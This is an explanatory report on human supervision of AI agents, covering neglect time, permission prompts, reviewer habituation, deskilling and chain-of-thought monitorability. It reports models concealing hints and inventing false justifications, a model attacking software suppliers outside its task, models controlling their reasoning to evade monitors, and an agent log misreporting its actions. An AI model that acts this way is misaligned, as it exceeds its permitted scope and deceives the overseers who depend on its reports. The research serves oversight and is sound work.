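Software agents can produce far more activity than robotaxis, since a company can start another thousand without buying anything. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a security incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). At ten seconds each, which is enough to skim a short message but not to understand a file, one person would need about 194 hours to go through them, or nearly five 40-hour weeks.

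Twenty readers could get through the material in about ten hours, but each would see only a twentieth of it. If one agent proposes something dangerous and another agrees to it 500 messages later, the two messages may go to different readers, neither of whom has reason to worry. So adding readers cuts the time needed to read everything more than the time needed to understand what is going on.

The fan-out formula can make such a fleet look manageable because neglect time, as used here, measures only how long an agent stays productive. If each agent works usefully for an hour and then needs one minute of attention, then by this calculation one person can serve 61 agents, and 20 people can serve 1,200. But an agent can delete a customer database in the first minute of an hour that counts as productive.

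To prevent harm, the supervisor should measure neglect time by how soon an agent could do something irreversible. If each agent may attempt such a step every 30 seconds, and checking it takes 15 seconds, the fan-out is 3, and the fleet needs 400 supervisors. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a manager who wants work to continue and one who wants to prevent disasters may reasonably choose very different staffing levels for the same agents.

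Agents can also increase the supervisor's load by starting other agents without asking her. If each of five agents starts ten helpers, she has 55 agents to watch. Richard and colleagues warn that delegation between agents raises the pace and scale of activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. Delegation can therefore shorten T while giving the supervisor more to understand. Limiting how many helpers an agent may start would at least keep the fleet at the size the company planned its staff for.

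### Designs that buy time

People can learn to react somewhat faster, but only within limits. Designers often have more control over T and can lengthen it in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

A system can announce an irreversible step and wait before taking it, so that a supervisor has time to cancel it. For example, an AI agent might wait ten minutes before sending a payment. The wait has to cover slow responses as well as average ones. In the earlier example, where the supervisor receives 50 requests an hour, she takes 6 minutes on average to respond, but about 19 percent of payments would still go out before she had dealt with them. For her to deal with 99 percent in time, the agent would have to wait about 28 minutes. With 57 requests an hour, it would have to wait more than an hour and a half.

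If the agent instead waited for approval, however long that took, a busy supervisor would hold up every supplier. Delay can also be harmful, for instance when the agent is trying to freeze a stolen bank card.

A delay gives the supervisor more time only if it also postpones the harm. Uber's one-second pause postponed braking, the protective step, while the car kept moving towards the woman at about 60 feet per second.

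**Reversible actions.** An agent that clears disk space could move files to a recycling folder that empties after 30 days. T then lasts 30 days instead of ending the instant a file is deleted, and a supervisor who checks the folder weekly has several chances to notice a mistake. The company pays for the storage, and it may keep sensitive files longer than it wants to or is allowed to.

Correcting a mistake afterwards works less well once other people or machines have acted on it. If an agent sets a price too low, the supervisor can correct it in a second, but customers may already have placed orders. If the agent emails confidential information, the supervisor can't undo the disclosure. The designer can only delay such actions, require approval for them or prevent the agent from taking them.

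Lowering a machine's speed gives its supervisor more time to intervene. After the Tempe crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 45 mph, a driver who spots a pedestrian 250 feet ahead has about 2.7 seconds before she must brake to stop in time, assuming the same hard braking as in Tempe. At 25 mph she has about 6.2 seconds, and if she still brakes too late, the car hits the pedestrian at a lower speed. The drawback is a slower journey. Uber also confined its tests to a one-mile loop, so it gathered experience of far fewer situations.

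A limit on how many actions an agent may take per hour has a similar effect. It does not make any single action less harmful, but limiting how much the agent controls does. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and had lost money by the end of the month. In a later version at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial because the agent controlled only a small shop. Its supervisors could take a long time to find its mistakes without much harm, but an agent that controls so little can't do very valuable work.

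**Safe stopping states.** A machine that can stop safely while it waits for help gives its supervisor almost unlimited time. Whether a stop is safe depends on its location. An Arizona executive order that the NTSB quotes describes a "minimal risk condition" as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of this condition needs a minimum standard, and he thinks the San Francisco jams show why. A robotaxi can wait for an hour in a parking space, but in an intersection it blocks other people, which is more serious if an ambulance needs to pass. Axios raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

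A better stopping state requires a car that can find a parking space and reach it without help. The operator can instead plan for emergencies, for example by withdrawing cars when a power cut begins or by keeping extra staff on call, though most of those staff would have nothing to do on most days. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo also promised to improve its software for power cuts. If the cars request fewer confirmations, the queue gets shorter, but nobody checks the decisions they make without one.

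**Automatic protection.** If T is shorter than the time any person needs to intervene, an automatic system has to take the protective step, as Bainbridge argued for reactors. The Volvo in Tempe came with emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the emergency braking on, the car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. It avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In most cases it didn't need to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to move clear. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

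Uber had used the one-second pause because automatic braking can also respond to hazards that aren't there. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, so unnecessary sudden stops were a reasonable worry, whatever caused those collisions. Uber and Volvo had also considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on priority rules so both systems could run together. Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph.

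## Do people keep paying attention when the machine is usually right?

The operator in the Tempe crash had time to see the pedestrian, but she was looking at her phone. A supervisor has little reason to keep watching a machine that is usually right, and supervision can then fail in several ways that are easy to confuse.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, falls the longer a person watches, but a break restores much of it. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned vigilance. Habituation is a decline in attention to a warning or request that has been harmless many times before, and it can happen even when the display isn't dull. A busy, wide-awake developer may click "allow" on an AI agent's fiftieth command without reading it, and may do the same the next morning. Over-trust is a mistaken belief that the machine is more reliable than it is. A developer who over-trusts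 an agent may read a strange command carefully and still approve it, because she assumes the agent has a good reason. Skill loss affects a developer who reads the command and has doubts, but can no longer tell what it would do after a year of letting the agent write such commands.

Some inattention is a sensible use of time. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day, each takes ten seconds to read properly, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. She will get a dangerous request about once every 100 working days, and reading every request over that time takes nearly 28 hours. That is worth it if the dangerous command would destroy the only copy of a customer database, but hardly so if she could restore the files in an hour. She can't tell which it is without reading the request, and after thousands of harmless ones she has stopped reading them properly.

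Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments on how people perform with different degrees of automation. A higher degree means the machine takes over more of the work, from gathering information through analysing it to choosing and carrying out an action. The more the machine did, the better people performed in routine operation, the worse they performed when it failed, and the poorer their situation awareness was. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. AI agents are well past that point, but all 18 experiments predate them, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

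### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode an automated check, called a classifier, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that supported the decision.

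A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request never ran anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent).

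Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers added so few because they caught only 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

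The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People don't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like, so the most likely reason is habituation or tiredness. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random when to show it. Testers who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, and they might have approved the command at any point.

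Fading attention also explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have blocked it and 874 would still have approved it. Some may already have had a habit of clicking through such requests. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no harm in running it in an environment with nothing of theirs in it. The vendor could have told these explanations apart by giving a comparison group plenty of time to judge whether the command was dangerous.

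Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that stops less often. The 89 percent is also hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

In a second comparison, which used real work, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems that customers depend on. If users follow that advice, the riskiest work stays in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse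 than it is.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that making people click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program that secretly steals data. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

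The experiment is good evidence that a permission request alone gives little protection, but much weaker evidence of how often developers would approve a dangerous command on their own company's systems, where they have something to lose.

### Refusing steps and refusing plans

Anthropic reports that in everyday use people refuse 3 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

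People who refuse only 3 percent of commands may still be reading them. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, even a perfectly attentive user would refuse very few. The rate is worrying mainly because the testers also approved most of the dangerous commands.

Refusals of plans are also ambiguous, since people may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach. A plan is easier to read than 50 separate commands because it is short, comes once and is in ordinary language. But a reasonable plan can still contain a dangerous step that nobody can see. For example, the agent may pick the wrong folder when it carries out "Remove old build files". Anthropic's experiment did not put a dangerous step into a plan, so it cannot show whether people would catch one more often in a plan than among separate commands. Approving plans probably helps a user notice that the agent has misunderstood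 the task, but individual destructive commands still need some other check.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

Programmers usually review one another's changes before adding them to a shared project. On the website GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests from AI agents. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten over about seven months in 2025.

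| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, first and second half of each reviewer's period | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approved, first and last tenth of reviews | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on the code per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from request to review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more trust, given in to a growing backlog, or become habituated. The researchers favour habituation combined with a heavier workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to have larger drops in comments, with a correlation of −0.56.

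Fewer comments and more approvals are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem. A comment usually points out something to fix, so better code would get fewer comments and more approvals even from a reviewer who reads every line. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality and that the agents were updated during the period. The longer wait before a review is also inconclusive, because it includes time when nobody was looking at the code.

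Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some other explanations. The size of pull requests stayed about the same, so the agents were not simply submitting smaller changes. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, which makes a general drift towards leniency unlikely. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so one improved product cannot explain the whole rise. However, most of the agents could still have improved together. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but for any one reviewer the two increase together and are hard to separate.

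The paper reports the same fall in requests for changes, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, between the two halves as between the first and last tenths. The figures for the halves are doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown by tenths implies a smaller fall, from roughly 9 to 7 percent.

Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved only 42 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for permission requests in Claude Code, so they were clearly not approving everything by reflex. The study shows that people change how they review an agent's work as they gain experience. To find out whether they miss more errors, someone would have to count the defects in the work they approved.

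### Do experienced users supervise more or less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the auto mode announcement, gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

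The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favourably, reporting that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 percent of turns still went uninterrupted.

The reasons users interrupt are better evidence of the quality of supervision than how often they do it. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic does not list preventing damage among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which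 need more guidance, and people who had a bad early experience may never reach 750 sessions.

Whether watching an agent and interrupting it is better supervision than approving each command depends on the kind of error. If an agent spends 20 minutes building the wrong feature, a user who watches its general direction will probably notice sooner than one who approves 60 commands one by one when each looks fine. But a user who relies on interrupting will usually be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database with a single command. So experienced users may well become better at steering an agent but less able to stop a sudden, irreversible mistake. If so, it would be sensible to keep a separate check for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimated at only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface.

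Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. These questions prompt a supervisor to look at the right time if the agent recognises when it needs help. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude most often stopped to ask which of two designs the user preferred, but this does not show that it would ask before doing something harmful.

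Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with permission requests supports it. The February study gives weaker support for relying on users to interrupt, because it did not measure how many harmful actions users stopped.

### Doctors who got used to AI

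Rest can restore a supervisor's attention, but a supervisor who has lost the skill to judge the work cannot regain it by concentrating harder. The most direct evidence on skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. The examination date then determined whether the tool was on, so doctors regularly worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent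 of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season, changes over time and other differences between patients as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suspected the workload. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier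 doctors may have looked less carefully.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to letting the tool direct their eyes, and this habit may have continued on days when it was off. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled less when they used such a tool.

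A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis took account of which doctor did each examination. The three with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase.

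The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, either. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, which overlaps with the Polish interval, where the smallest fall is 11 percent. Hospitals should take the risk seriously, but neither study shows that AI permanently damages doctors' skills.

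### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these problems into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. But the user also has her own work to do, and the agent's plans, commands and results arrive faster than she can review them, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Like Bainbridge's operators, she also loses practice as the machine does more, which leaves her least prepared for the rare failures when she is most needed. If developers also train agents on the approvals she gives when tired, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

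Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help only a user who still has the attention and skill to use them. The third is that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. The researchers reply that nobody has yet shown such agents to be possible and that current laws require supervision anyway.

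The argument is more convincing about attention than about skill. The experiment with permission requests and the older research on automation both suggest that people check less when a machine seldom fails. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on a study of brain activity during essay writing and on developers' own reports, neither of which measures how well anyone supervises an agent. The Norwegian trial also gives reason to doubt that every loss is lasting. Supervision may not be the cause either, since a developer who delegates her programming to an agent would lose at least as much practice if she never checked its work.

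Mitchell and colleagues propose changes that developers can make to the agent's interface and changes that organisations deploying agents can make to people's jobs. Some, such as scheduled breaks and not rewarding people for how much they approve, need little justification. They do not test the others, but earlier experiments are relevant to several of them.

**Friction** makes a person think before she accepts the machine's answer, for instance by having her record her own decision first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 people making decisions about food with help from an AI system. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Developers who already switch off permission requests would probably switch off friction too if they could.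 People may also start clicking through a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" without thinking once they have seen it fifty times.

**Practice without the machine** can restore attention within a session. In a flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people who watched an automated engine monitor missed many of its failures. Some of them then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than people whose monitor had stayed automatic. The experiment does not show that occasional practice preserves a skill for years. The Polish doctors performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Alternating between assisted and unassisted work may therefore not be enough unless someone also checks the unassisted work and tells people what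 they missed.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests, though they did not test this. A new reviewer may be more suspicious, but she doesn't yet know where the agent tends to fail. Rotating reviewers among several agents they already know would preserve more of that knowledge than replacing them with newcomers.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest **seeded errors**, mistakes an organisation plants in the agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. These might improve attention as well as measure it, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for an object and found that they missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained it, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. If the developer who gets 100 requests a day also gets one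 harmless seeded error, she has something to catch every day instead of once in 100 working days.

Seeded errors are a poor short-run measure of any one person's attention. A supervisor who gets one a week and catches five of the first ten has a true detection rate between about 19 and 81 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An organisation can get a useful estimate much sooner by pooling a whole team's results. The seeded errors also have to resemble real failures, or people will learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance, so an organisation should decide beforehand whether a missed error leads to a break and more training or to a mark on someone's record.

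## Does the machine's explanation show the supervisor why it acted?

A supervisor who wants to know why an AI agent did something usually starts with the agent's own account. A language model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers or acts, and researchers call this text its chain of thought. Nothing guarantees that this text records the real cause of the action, even though it reads like a transcript of what went on inside the model. The model produces it one word at a time, like any other text.

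An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the behaviour. Whether the supervisor understands it and whether it helps her decide better are separate questions. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices holds back a payment to a printing firm, and explains that the invoice has the same number as one it paid in March.

The explanation may be unfaithful even if the supervisor understands it and decides correctly. She looks up the March invoice, sees that the new one is a duplicate and cancels the payment. But the agent held the payment because of an old note in its memory to delay every invoice from this printer. Next month it will hold a valid invoice, and she will not know why.

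Or the duplicate invoice number may be the real reason the agent acted, but the agent reports it in forty lines of database codes that the supervisor cannot follow. The length of the message worries her, so she phones the printer, who admits sending the invoice twice. The explanation led to a better decision even though she never understood it.

Finally, a faithful explanation that the supervisor understands may lead her to a worse decision. Suppose the printing company reused the invoice number on purpose, because the second invoice is for the unpaid half of the same order. Without an explanation, she would have opened the invoice and read this at the top. But the agent's reason sounds sensible, so she cancels the payment without opening the invoice.

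### Testing faithfulness with hints

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers create a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

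faithfulness rate = (switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used this test. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to use the hints but acknowledged them in less than 2 percent of cases. Instead, they often invented false arguments for the wrong answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

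Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text changed the answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

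These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When he instead used a keyword search, with three other models voting on unclear cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, one method gave 68.3 percent and the other 98.9 percent on the same texts. A supervisor should therefore not treat a published faithfulness rate as a fixed property of a model.

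The differences between kinds of hint are more useful to a supervisor.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

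The models' reasoning revealed the influence of cues that suggested cheating more often than the influence of social pressure. If a supervisor tells an agent which conclusion she expects, its reasoning may not reveal that it simply agreed with her.

When an agent's reasoning mentions an improper influence, that is also strong evidence that the influence changed the answer, while the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that nothing did. Suppose an improper influence changes the answer in 10 of every 100 cases, and the agent never mentions an influence that had no effect. At the highest rate of mention Young found, about 9 of the 10 appear in the reasoning, and an answer with no mention has about a 1 percent chance of being affected. At the lowest rate, only 4 appear. The supervisor then has good reason to intervene on those 4 answers, but the chance that any one of the other 96 is affected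 has fallen only from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

A supervisor who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses keywords to sort 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. It mentioned the hint in its answer in only about a third of cases. A model can mention a hint and claim to ignore it, so a mention is a weaker standard than an acknowledgement. But a supervisor who reads the mention still knows what to investigate.

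Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have criticised the hint test. Exame reports that they showed a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. In one such measure, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer apparently did not depend on the written reasoning. Young describes earlier work of this kind on Claude models, in which the reasoning influenced the answer much more in some tasks than in others.

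The hint experiments also differ from ordinary work, where nobody has planted a hint and the supervisor can't compare runs with and without one. The results show that a model can leave a decisive factor out of its explanation, but they don't measure how often an agent does so when it pays invoices.

### What the written steps can still reveal

Stated reasoning can be incomplete and still help someone catch a dangerous action, so researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. If an agent writes that it will delete the backups to make room, the supervisor can stop the deletion even if the agent doesn't say why it chose the backups rather than old videos.

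Reasoning can also show whether an agent misunderstood a rule or disregarded it. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, although the suppliers were not part of its task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. A list of its actions alone would not have revealed this. The behaviour became much rarer when the researchers told the model that anything they had not listed was off limits, so some of it depended on how they had worded the limits, even though the model had often recognised them.

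A more general reason to expect useful traces is that a model can't do some hard tasks without writing. A person can multiply two small numbers in her head but needs paper for large ones. Similarly, a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next word. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a supervisor can read them too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called this written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety. It also warned that the opportunity may be fragile and that supervisors who read the reasoning will still miss some misbehaviour.

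The scope of this argument depends on how much a model can do without writing out its working, which has grown quickly. AISI measured this with mathematics problems graded by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the results, reports a limit of about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, with no written working.

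Mathematics may not be a good guide to other work, and both times are estimates. Regardless, the argument is weakest for actions that need little thought. An agent has to write a good deal down to plan a month-long research project but not to delete the wrong folder, and the deletion may be the more pressing danger for the supervisor.

### The decline in monitorability

The outlook seemed better in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models mostly could not shape their written reasoning on request, for instance by following instructions about what to include. A model that cannot control what it writes in its reasoning is less able to mislead someone who reads it.

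Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Financial Express, when the reasoning ran to roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions to change it 60.9 percent of the time, against 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

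OpenAI qualified this, noting that its findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that it saw no evidence of reasoning concealed in a kind of code. It concluded that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better overall than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop in flags is only partly reassuring, because a monitor that reads the reasoning will also raise fewer flags if the reasoning has become less revealing. OpenAI does have other evidence of better behaviour, such as greater resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

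AISI reached a similar view from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网, although recent models are better at leaving out content on request, they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't measure how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

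Ordinary progress in AI is partly why a model's written reasoning can become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also do more without writing out their reasoning, as can models with some newer architectures. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI considers its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

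Astra uses one such architecture, the looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it produces a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard. Such a standard would have to limit a technique that makes models more capable, so companies would have a reason to break it unless it also bound their competitors.

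An agent's written reasoning is still worth reading when it is available. A plan in it to do something harmful is still a good reason to stop the agent, but the absence of such a plan is now a weaker reason to let the agent continue than it once was.

### What people notice in an agent's steps

Even a complete and honest record helps only if the supervisor can find the error in it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The agent lists its planned steps, describes each action, adds summaries and keeps screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with experience of agents.

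In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display while the agent worked on three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Finding all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. Working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

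The single failure with the pizza order shows how a record can mislead. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the basket, but the browser showed only two.

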